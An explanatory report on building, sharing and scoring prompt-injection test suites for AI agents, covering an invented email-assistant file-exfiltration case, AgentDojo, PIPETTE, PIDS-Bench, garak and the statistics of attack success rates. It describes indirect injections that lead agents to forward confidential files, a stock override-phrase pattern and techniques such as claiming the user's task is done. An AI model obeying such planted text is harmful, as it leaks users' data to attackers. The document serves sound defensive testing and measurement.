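# Shared prompt-injection test suites: packaging, leakage, staleness and comparable results

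## Injection test suites and the two teams that share them

A prompt injection is text that gets an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions. Organisations that deploy AI agents (programs in which a language model reads material, picks actions and carries them out through software tools) collect these attacks as tests, which they rerun whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. The security team and the applied AI team do most of this work. The security team looks for attacks and judges their risk, while the applied AI team builds the product and keeps changing it. Both teams use the same tests to answer different questions, so a result that answers one team's question can mislead the other.

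The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the comparison falsely reassures people. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database so that it can never be treated as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which passages are instructions and which are data. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and that organisations should manage it as an ongoing risk.

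That is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but people who defend large products say similar things. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that this is not a problem one solves and then leaves behind. Without a cure, a team can't check its defence once and discard the tests, so the tests have to stay useful over time.

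These teams can learn rather little from real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, although relatively few incidents have been recorded. OWASP (2026) describes that edition as grounded in thousands of real AI security incidents, but prompt injection's top place seems to reflect what practitioners expect more than a count of past injections. For now, much of the evidence comes from attacks that organisations stage against themselves.

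### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts injections by who carries them out. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who enters text that overrides the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), perhaps to read those instructions or misuse the system's tools. An indirect injection comes from a third party who may never use the system but controls something it will read later, and the victim is often the user. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers. David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

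In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by writing material that its maker trained it to refuse. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept confusing the two. His definitions, which a personal site quotes in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, treat injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters in the model itself. Usage has not settled, though. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and NIST points out that an indirect injection can use jailbreak techniques to displace the developer's instructions.

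The distinction matters for scoring tests. With a jailbreak, the scorer usually has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. With an indirect injection, the action itself may be ordinary. An email assistant is supposed to send files, so the fault lies in who gave the order. A model could refuse every dangerous request from a user and still send files to a stranger, so a buyer can learn little about injection from a good jailbreak score.

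### An email assistant, and the words for testing it

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read messages, search the company's files and send mail. A tester on the security team sends an employee a dull message about a meeting, with an instruction in text that the employee's screen does not show. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message, searches for the file that the hidden instruction describes, and forwards it to an outside address that the tester controls. It also produces a decent summary, so the employee notices nothing.

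The company and the finding are invented, but the pattern is real. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the conversation already contains sensitive information and the user asks for a summary of the latest email, whose contents the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the information to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent just writes the summary. The harm from a successful attack depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to them. With the invented assistant's tools, an attacker could search the company's files and email out what they found.

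The payload is the exact text of the hidden instruction. The goal is what the attack is meant to achieve, here getting the file out of the company. The terms are separate because many payloads can serve the same goal. A test case contains everything needed to run and score an attack: the employee's request, the mailbox with the planted message, the files, the tools and a success check. The success check is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether the attack succeeded. For the email assistant, it could be a short program that searches the sent mail for the tester's address and the file. A suite is a maintained collection of test cases, and the harness is the software that runs them against a system and records the outcome.

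Other organisations use different terms for much the same things. In an engineering post from January 2026, Anthropic calls a test case a "task", each attempt at it a "trial", the scoring logic a "grader" and the full record of an attempt a "transcript". In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds its tests from "hijacking scenarios", each of which pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious one that the agent encounters in its data.

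Running the suite produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the success check counts as met, given a stated number of attempts at each. If a suite contains 40 goals and the assistant carries out 6 of them when the harness tries each once, the rate is 15%. The definition includes the number of attempts because a model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the fifth.

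The success check may also be wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the criterion a tester cares about from the judge that stands in for it, and describes the judge as often highly imperfect. For example, a program that looks only for an attachment would record a safe result if the assistant pasted the file's contents into the body of the message.

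### Three uses of one attack

The tester's message first serves as proof that a fault exists, and one success is enough. A failed attack proves much less, since a different wording might have worked. For a successful attack, Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) recommends recording the input, the system's response, the control that failed and enough context for an engineer who was not there to reproduce the behaviour. Red teaming means attacking one's own system under controlled conditions. Braintrust sells software for storing and rerunning such tests, so it has a commercial interest in promoting them, but its engineering advice is conventional.

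Once the applied AI team has repaired the fault, the same message can become a regression test, which reruns a known case to check whether the fault has come back. In a plausible example from Braintrust, an engineer adds a line to the system prompt to stop a particular attack, but only the red team's report records the reason. Months later, a colleague tidying the prompt finds the line clumsy and deletes it. If the case is in a suite, the next run exposes the mistake. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* adds that a mature regression suite should have a high pass rate, because its purpose is to protect what already works.

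Measuring robustness requires more, because the team has to estimate how often attacks would succeed beyond the handful in the suite. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, nobody disputes the figures for those patients, but doctors care about patients outside the trial, and applying the results to them needs its own justification. Payloads in a suite represent other attacks in a similar way, but less well, because attackers choose their wording after looking for what works. NIST therefore holds that a defence must be shown to withstand unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind tries to test for this with a suite of adaptive attacks, which testers or programs revise in response to the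 system under test. Google DeepMind runs the suite against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models.

A case can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Suppose the payload in the invented finding opens with a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and the applied AI team adds a filter that blocks any email containing that phrase. When the team reruns the case, the file is not sent. The case is now a good regression test, because it will fail if anyone removes the filter and the file goes out again. But it is almost worthless as a measurement. David C warns against this sort of filter because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. If the suite held fifty cases that all opened with the same phrase, the filter could cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero, while an attacker who chose other words would get the file as easily as before.

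The problem extends beyond crude filters. In *AgentDojo*, a public framework for testing agents, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack. CAISI found that one model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks written for it still succeeded.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. A payload that works once in fifty attempts is enough to prove a fault, since even one leaked file is a security failure, but it makes a poor regression test. With one attempt per run, the test would pass 98% of the time with the fault still there, and even with 25 attempts per run it would miss the fault about 60% of the time. Adaptive attacks suit measurement because they change with the system, but when an attack changes between runs, an engineer who sees a different result cannot easily tell whether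 the product got worse or the attack got better.

### What each team wants

The security team wants to find new faults. Rerunning a case that the product has passed for six months is mostly a chore for this team, and Braintrust sells automated reruns partly as a way to free testers to look at parts of the system no one has attacked. The team also wants to keep its findings confidential. Until the fault is fixed, someone could use the tester's message to steal files from the live product, and the evidence may include real customer data.

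Accurate measurement is another reason for the security team to keep its attacks secret. If the people who tune the assistant can read the attacks used to grade it, they may, in good faith, fix its responses to those particular wordings and improve the score more than the product. But builders who never see a good attack are unlikely to get better at testing their own defences. NIST wants people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and says they often do this poorly because it is difficult and slow, so new defences look powerful and soon fail.

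To ship its product, the applied AI team edits prompts, swaps models, connects new document sources, changes what the assistant may do with its tools and upgrades software libraries. Any of these changes can reopen an old fault. Braintrust recommends running the adversarial suite after each one, with a small sample of cases while work is in progress and the full set before the change goes in. A single regression on a safety-critical case should block the change, however good the average is. Engineers will put up with this only if the suite is fast, which rules out attacks that a skilled person improvises over an afternoon. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, which is about coding agents, shows a local suite that finishes in under five seconds and leaves overall trends to larger batches of runs.

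Stability matters as much as speed. Engineers learn to simply rerun a test that fails one day and passes the next with no change in between. A harness can also mislead them in less obvious ways. Arize recounts a case from Buleandra, an engineer on Anthropic's Applied AI team, in which an apparent improvement came largely from the model avoiding a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once he repaired the harness, so the score had reflected a real difference but suggested the wrong cause.

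So the security team's most valuable attacks are new and secret, while the applied AI team can only work with attacks it knows and can run at will. When the security team hands over an attack, it becomes more useful as a regression test but less useful as a measurement. I doubt any arrangement avoids this tradeoff entirely.

### What the forwarded file leaves open

At the invented company, the security team has the planted message, a record of what the assistant did and a copy of the file in the tester's inbox. The message alone would not let an engineer reproduce the finding, because the attack also depended on the mailbox's other contents, the file search and the assistant's permission to write to outside addresses. The file may list real salaries, which the team should not include in the test. The team therefore has to decide what to hand over.

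Someone also has to decide how to score the case. The assistant might find the file, draft the message and then stop to ask the employee for confirmation, or it might send the wrong file to the right address. Reasonable people could disagree about whether each outcome counts as a success for the attacker.

The engineer who repairs the fault presumably needs to see the payload. It is less clear whether a contractor who adjusts the prompt or the outside firm that supplies the model needs it, and each extra copy adds another chance of a leak.

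The hardest question is how to interpret next year's score. Suppose the company finds more attacks of this kind, builds a suite from them and measures an attack success rate of 30%. A year later, with a new model and a new filter, the same payloads succeed 5% of the time. The assistant may have become much harder to attack, or the company may only have become good at stopping last year's emails.

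## The parts of a reusable test case

Reproducing the tester's finding takes more than the planted message. A complete case has eight parts: the starting environment, the employee's legitimate request, the attacker's goal, the injection's location, the payload, the success check, a matching harmless case, and a record of origin and severity. A case with a missing part will often still run, but the result tends to look safe because the attack wasn't properly tested.

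### From the finding to a case

The starting environment is the mailbox, files and tools as they were before the employee typed the request. If the file that the hidden instruction describes is missing, the assistant finds nothing to send, and the harness records a failed attack. Someone has to replace the real salary file with a fake one that the same search would find. Debenedetti and colleagues filled AgentDojo with dummy emails, calendar entries and documents. They wrote some by hand and generated others with language models, then checked all the generated data.

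The employee's request gives the assistant a reason to open the planted message and affects which tools it can use. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues tried a defence on GPT-4o in which the model chose its tools before reading any outside data, so an assistant asked only to read had no tool for sending anything. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. But in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's own task are enough to carry out the attack, so the defence can't help. A request to summarise the mail is therefore a different test from a request to summarise it and send the result to a colleague, even if the planted message is identical.

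A test case should record the attacker's goal and the payload as separate entries. The team needs the exact payload to rerun the attack that worked, and the goal to know what any replacement payload is supposed to achieve.

A test case needs to specify the injection's location more precisely than "in the mailbox". Otherwise, an engineer might put the text in a message that the assistant never opens and record a failed attack. For each user task, AgentDojo stores a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so an attack's author can see which items the agent will need to read. The position within an item also matters: against GPT-4o, injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, with average success rates of up to 70%.

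The success check must specify in advance how to score ambiguous outcomes, such as a message that the assistant drafts but never sends. One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel suite is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the check requires both, so the attack scored 0%. A company that worries mainly about leaked information would do better to split that goal into two cases.

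Origin means who found the attack, when and against which version of the product, or which public collection it came from. Severity is the harm a successful attack would cause. Without it, a leaked salary file and an unwanted calendar entry count equally in an average, and the applied AI team can't follow Braintrust's advice to block a change over a single safety-critical regression. A team that receives a case from another source should reassess its severity, because the harm depends on what the team's assistant can access.

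### How AgentDojo builds its cases

At its release in 2024, AgentDojo had four simulated environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks and a set of attacker goals, and the framework pairs every task with every goal in the same environment. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9. That makes 97 user tasks, and the number of security cases is

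40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

These cases get their payloads from a separate attack, a small program that takes a goal and returns text for each placeholder in the environment's data. The placeholders mark places where an attacker could write, such as the body of an email. A researcher with a new way of phrasing injections can write one such program and run it against all 629 cases without changing the tasks, goals or checks.

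AgentDojo determines whether an attack worked from the state of the environment, much as the email case's check searches the sent mail. To determine whether the agent did the user's task, a separate check compares the environment before and after the run and reads the agent's answer.

Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, though it would have been easier, because a payload strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. Fixed programs also make mistakes, but they make the same ones every time. Someone has to write a check for every task and every goal, however, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the framework may need to automate this work before it can cover many more.

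### Harmless cases that look like attacks

An assistant that refuses to read email has an attack success rate of zero, so a suite made up only of attacks would rank it first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that refusing is enough against a jailbreak but not against an indirect injection, where the agent has to ignore the planted text and still use the data around it.

They measured what happens when a defence doesn't manage this. In their tests, the agent lost any tool output that the PromptGuard filter flagged. With a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and payloads that imitate chat formatting, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%. The agent finished the user's task in 16.19% of runs with PromptGuard, compared with 31.90% with no defence.

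So each attack needs a twin, which is the same mailbox and request without the planted message. AgentDojo runs its 97 user tasks without attacks for this purpose. A twin will show that an assistant has stopped working, but not that it has begun to mistake ordinary mail for attacks, so the suite also needs harmless messages that resemble injections. In the invented company, an employee might ask for a summary of a security newsletter about hidden text in emails.

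*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses 1,472 harmless prompts that look like injections to test injection detectors, classifiers that screen text before it reaches the model. Shire and Kim chose 872 of the prompts by topic from public collections, and the other 600 were written for the purpose. Two people separately labelled a sample of 200 as harmless or not, and agreed on 199.

Their strongest detector on the ordinary test had an F1 score of 0.988 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of the public look-alikes and 48.1% of the purpose-written ones. Security vocabulary seems to cause many of these false alarms, since a crude keyword filter that caught only 3.5% of attacks still flagged 22.9% of the look-alikes.

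Shire and Kim designed this set to provoke false alarms, so these rates don't imply that an email filter would block a third of ordinary email. Even a false-alarm rate of around 1% can be too high when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and it would block about 13 harmless inputs for each attack it caught.

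To reduce false alarms, Shire and Kim added 419 purpose-written look-alikes to the detector's training data, none of which appeared in the test. False alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The overall rate fell from 38.3% to 18.4%, which would not have shown that the improvement was confined to the purpose-written prompts. Shire and Kim could see this because every row was labelled with its origin.

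A company that writes all its own look-alikes and then tunes on similar ones could easily fool itself in this way. It would do better to take some from real mail, with private details replaced. *PIDS-Bench* tests a detector on single English prompts, so its percentages don't apply to an agent with a mailbox, but the risk of testing only on one's own examples presumably does.

### Four ways to package a case

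Teams pass attacks around in four main forms, which differ in how much of the case travels with the payload.

| Form | What another team can reuse | What breaks when tools or prompts differ |
|---|---|---|
| List of strings | The wording, to test a filter or as material for new payloads | Payloads may name a tool, user or model that the new system doesn't have |
| Recorded conversation | The exact run-up to the failure, and proof that it happened | The old tool calls may not exist, or the new agent might never have made them |
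| Runnable environment | The requests, goals, data and checks, with new payloads if needed | The team has to rebuild the tools to match its product, and adjust the checks |
| Attack-generating program | The method of search, aimed at a new system | The program may need a new connection to the system, and its results depend on the attacking model and the number of attempts |

A list of strings is the easiest form of test case to share, but also the easiest to misread. Debenedetti and colleagues tested how the names in a payload affect its success rate. A version that referred only to "the model" and "the user" succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. Using both correct names raised the rate to 53.1%, while using the wrong user's name lowered it to 23.2% and the wrong model's name to 25.1%. A company that borrows another's list without changing the names could therefore accidentally halve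 the attack success rate it measures. Replacing the names with blanks that the harness fills in would prevent this.

A recorded conversation keeps the context but also freezes the agent's earlier choices. Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar criticism of an older benchmark, InjecAgent, which feeds a model one malicious tool output directly and so doesn't test the planning that would have led to it. Suppose the company's next assistant reads only the senders and subject lines before deciding what to open. A replay that starts with the planted message already open would miss this difference, which might be what protects the new product.

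The open-source scanner garak is built around prompts and responses. Its documented components include probes, which produce the attacking prompts, and generators, which are the models under attack. "Buffs" alter the attacks, harnesses organise the run and evaluators report the results. Detectors in garak check whether an attack succeeded, so the term has a different meaning from the one in *PIDS-Bench*. Each probe lists the detectors that should score it.

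Each row in garak's run report has a type. The row for an attempt has an identifier and a status, which shows whether garak never sent the attempt, got a response but no score, or got both. Other rows hold the results behind each score, and a separate log lists the successful attacks. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the logs also store details of the model and the prompts. Several detectors can score the same responses, and in an example from garak's *reading the results*, one detector fails a model on 3 of 20 outputs that had already passed another detector. Each score therefore has to be recorded with the name of the detector that produced it.

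None of those components corresponds to the company's mailbox. To run the email case, the team would probably have to put the whole assistant, including its fake files, in the generator's position and write its own detector for the sent mail. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, suits attacks that take several messages. AI Era's *Garak*, an unsigned comparison, describes garak's attacks as single and fixed, and PyRIT's as stateful sequences that users can combine. To reuse such a sequence, another team would need the order of the messages and whatever rule chose each one, since a single string can't hold either.

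Programs that generate attacks adapt best to a new system, but they still need an environment to attack and can require many runs. He et al. used two such programs, each of which tries up to about 250 payloads on every pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal. Running both on 420 pairings could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence, so they used only 40 pairings. They also had to choose attacking models that had been modified not to refuse, because ordinary models often decline to write injections. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, the manual for another testing toolkit, classifies such refusals as "errored", separate from "breached" and "defended". A harness without that third state could count the attacker's refusal as a success for the defence.

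For the email finding, the runnable environment is the best master copy. The team can attach the recording as evidence and keep the payloads in a list, with blanks for the names. Building the environment takes more work than saving a string, but only this form, of the four, lets another team change the payload and still know what a success would look like.

### What counts as one case

Suppose the company writes 10 employee requests, 4 attacker goals and 25 wordings, and runs every combination. It could truthfully claim 1,000 attacks, 40 cases or 4 goals. Forty is the most useful figure for a suite, because wordings change while the situation and its check stay the same. AgentDojo counts its 629 cases this way, but they aren't 629 independent pieces of evidence, because they share 27 goals. Each workspace goal appears in 40 cases, so a model that learns to recognise one goal can improve 40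 results at once.

Wordings inflate a count much faster, because a program can keep producing them indefinitely. The November 2026 *PIPETTE* paper (He et al.) gives some evidence that the extra wordings may add little. It reports tests of two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B. Both programs learn by trial and error, with a reward for each attack that works. Across 560 pairings of a user task with a goal, PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% and found 4,282.

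He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three kinds of attack absent from both training collections, and took the worst of the three results for each copy. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the cases, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

They attribute this to the programs repeating themselves. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, it can collect more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy its variety feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

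To compare attacks by technique rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. A second model graded how well that list accounted for attacks outside the collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. They also built a program that earns an extra reward for new techniques. It reached about 0.60 and collected 8,299 working attacks, more than RL-Hammer or PISmith. The copy trained on those attacks still did best, with a worst result of 20%, so a large collection evidently does no harm if it's varied.

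Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* correctly notes that the larger collection, PISmith's, produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. In the headline comparison, 19 cases were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller. The other two gaps were 11 against 10 and 8 against 6, and in the fourth comparison PISmith's collection did better, with 5 hijacked against 6. Most of the effect therefore comes from one comparison on 40 cases.

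He et al. chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo. The models compared were small, as was the model that wrote the adaptive attacks. Nobody has checked the technique grades against human judgement. He et al. don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the gap.

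The experiment concerns training data, but repetition distorts test scores too, as in the example of fifty cases that all open with one stock phrase. If each payload had a technique label, the team could report results by technique as well as in total. Help Net Security likewise advises buyers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered. Rewordings are still worth keeping under the case they belong to. If 25 versions of the meeting message all fail as attacks after a repair, the engineer knows the fix covers more than the original text.

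## When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the argument covers any test that produces an attack success rate. It applies to the invented company, whose managers will want to conclude that the email assistant has become safer because its measured rate was 30% one year and 5% the next. It also applies to a buyer comparing two vendors' published rates.

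### The argument, step by step

As in the clinical-trial comparison, an attack success rate describes only the attempts the company ran. Anyone who concludes from it that the assistant is safer is using it to estimate something broader than those attempts.

That quantity depends on the criteria for success, the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions of the attack. For the email assistant, the criterion might be that a confidential file reaches an outside address. The goals might be stealing salary lists, contracts and passwords, in some assumed proportion. The conditions might be that the attacker can send the employee one email, can't see the system prompt, and faces an assistant with its filter on. If the company changes any of these, it is estimating a different quantity, even if it still calls the result an "attack success rate".

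Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. First, the quantities they are meant to measure must be comparable, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients were recruited. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. The goals in the suite must represent the goals the claim is about, and the success check must agree with the success criteria.

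Running the same test on both systems does not guarantee either condition. If a developer has trained the newer system on the test material, the test no longer measures the same thing on both. The tests also don't have to be identical. A team measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but can compare the results if one definition of toxic speech covers both. Similarly, two email assistants may face entirely different payloads from adaptive attacks and still get comparable rates, provided the attacker has the same goals, knowledge and budget against each.

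A definition can also be exact but measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Everyone could apply this test without error, but it would not measure what anyone means by safety.

The distribution of attackers' goals is the hardest part to supply. A company that studies jailbreaks could sample its users' real requests, but hardly anyone has a comparable record of real injections. Attack success rates for injections therefore can't yet estimate how often real attackers succeed. They can support the narrower claim that one system resisted a specified attacker with specified goals better than another. That is probably enough for most release decisions, as long as nobody presents it as a claim about overall risk.

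### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to change without noticing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

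The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their jailbreak method against one version of the Llama 2 chat model, and 31% for a rival method. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the two methods had very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per harmful request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The rival method spent 500 steps refining a piece of text to add to the request, then sampled a single response. The published figures therefore don't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the rival method's 500 intermediate texts.

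More recent results include the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and four other models with a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, and Anthropic published the results in November 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the values from the chart. The table compares them with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

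| Model, all with "thinking" on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: formula | 10 attempts: reported | 100 attempts: formula | 100 attempts: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 53% | 41.9% | over 99.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 58% | 51.1% | over 99.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 74% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |
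| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |

The formula overestimates the success rate for every model at both ten and a hundred attempts. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from under 5 points at ten attempts to 36 at a hundred. The formula uses the same p for every scenario, but the scenarios in a benchmark aren't equally hard. Attacks succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Further attempts on the easy scenarios don't raise the rate, because those already count as successes.

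A simple split comes close to the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose the attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. The rates would then be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Real scenarios surely vary more than this, and other splits would fit about as well but give different rates beyond a hundred attempts. Under the simple split, a thousand attempts would still break only 63% of scenarios, whereas if the remaining 37% were merely very hard, the rate would keep rising. The three published numbers are not enough to tell which is true.

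Attempts may also depend on one another. If the benchmark draws several payloads that use the same technique and the first fails in a scenario, the rest will probably fail there too. An adaptive attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure, but this doesn't always make up for the hard scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports results from Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan. In coding tasks with extended thinking off, Shade succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200, while the formula would have predicted 75% for 200 attempts.

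A team can't convert a one-attempt rate into a hundred-attempt rate, or the reverse, without the results for each scenario. The order of the models can also change with the number of attempts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had the same attack success rate after one attempt, but after a hundred, GPT-5.1's rate was about four percentage points lower.

### What repetition does by itself

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts can explain a high success rate. They gave two Llama 2 chat models the 100 harmful requests from Huang and colleagues' study and used the same 49 settings for how randomly a model picks its next word. But they took 49 responses to each request under every setting, to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of trying many times.

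With the larger model, about 20% of single responses counted as successes, and this barely changed between settings except at the highest randomness. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some settings make the model more vulnerable is therefore mostly untrue for a single response. However, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily as randomness increased. When there is little randomness, a request tends to work nearly every time or never, so repeating it gains little. More randomness lowers the chance for many of the requests that used to work but gives others a small chance where they had none, which leaves the average about the same. With 49 tries, a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success.

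In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues used 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request. Chu and colleagues' baseline, the plain request without a jailbreak, got only one try. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. Most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on that model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent it the plain request 50 times at high randomness, it succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. The two studies used different success checks, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a jailbreak method has shown little benefit if it doesn't clearly beat repeating the plain request.

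A security team could apply the same standard to its own payloads. If a tester reports that an elaborate new payload got the file out in 8 of 10 scenarios within 50 attempts, the team should first run the old payload 50 times for comparison.

The same attack data can give very different success rates depending on the unit of counting. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest that supplied Gray Swan's benchmark, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in March and April 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The average rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate per target behaviour was 100%, because the attackers got every model to commit every violation on the list. A vendor could accurately report any of these rates and choose the one that suited its argument.

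### Which goals, and under which conditions

Even when the number of attempts is the same, whether two attack success rates can be compared also depends on the attackers' goals. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether complying with Chu and colleagues' "harmful" requests would violate the usage policies the requests were meant to test. In several cases it plainly wouldn't, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared all ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and clearly wouldn't violate it for two. Many of the borderline requests began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully say yes without doing anything forbidden.

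Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a weakness despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The audit suggests that much of what they counted was ordinary compliance with acceptable requests. It covers only ten requests and relies on the auditors' reading of a policy, but even if some of its verdicts are disputable, a category with one clear violation in ten is a poor measure of violations.

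The equivalent mistake with injections is to include goals that do no harm. An assistant that ends its summary with a cheerful greeting because a planted message asked it to has followed an outsider's instruction, which may be worth knowing. But if a company mixes such goals with file theft, its attack success rate will mostly reflect the proportion of each. Rates of 40% for calendar tampering and 10% for file theft also wouldn't show that the assistant protects files better, because the calendar payloads may have been stronger.

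According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks in the contest that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes these attacks as "very strong". The 4.7% is therefore the chance that one attack from this pool succeeds, and an arbitrary malicious email would presumably succeed less often.

The mix of direct and indirect attacks also matters. In the contest, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. But when Gray Swan added direct injections and jailbreaks to the indirect injections in its benchmark, every model's attack success rate rose. The results probably conflict because the contest and the benchmark used different attacks, so neither result shows that one kind is harder to resist in general. Anthropic's system card has separate charts for the benchmark with and without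 the direct attacks. The chart that Willison copied is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either.

People also omit or misstate test conditions when they repeat a figure. VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing methods attributed the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to coding environments. Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.5 were much lower, at 0.3% or 0.7% for one attempt and 10.0% or 17.5% for 200, depending on whether extended thinking was on. The kind of task can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that every attack on the next version, Opus 4.6, failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

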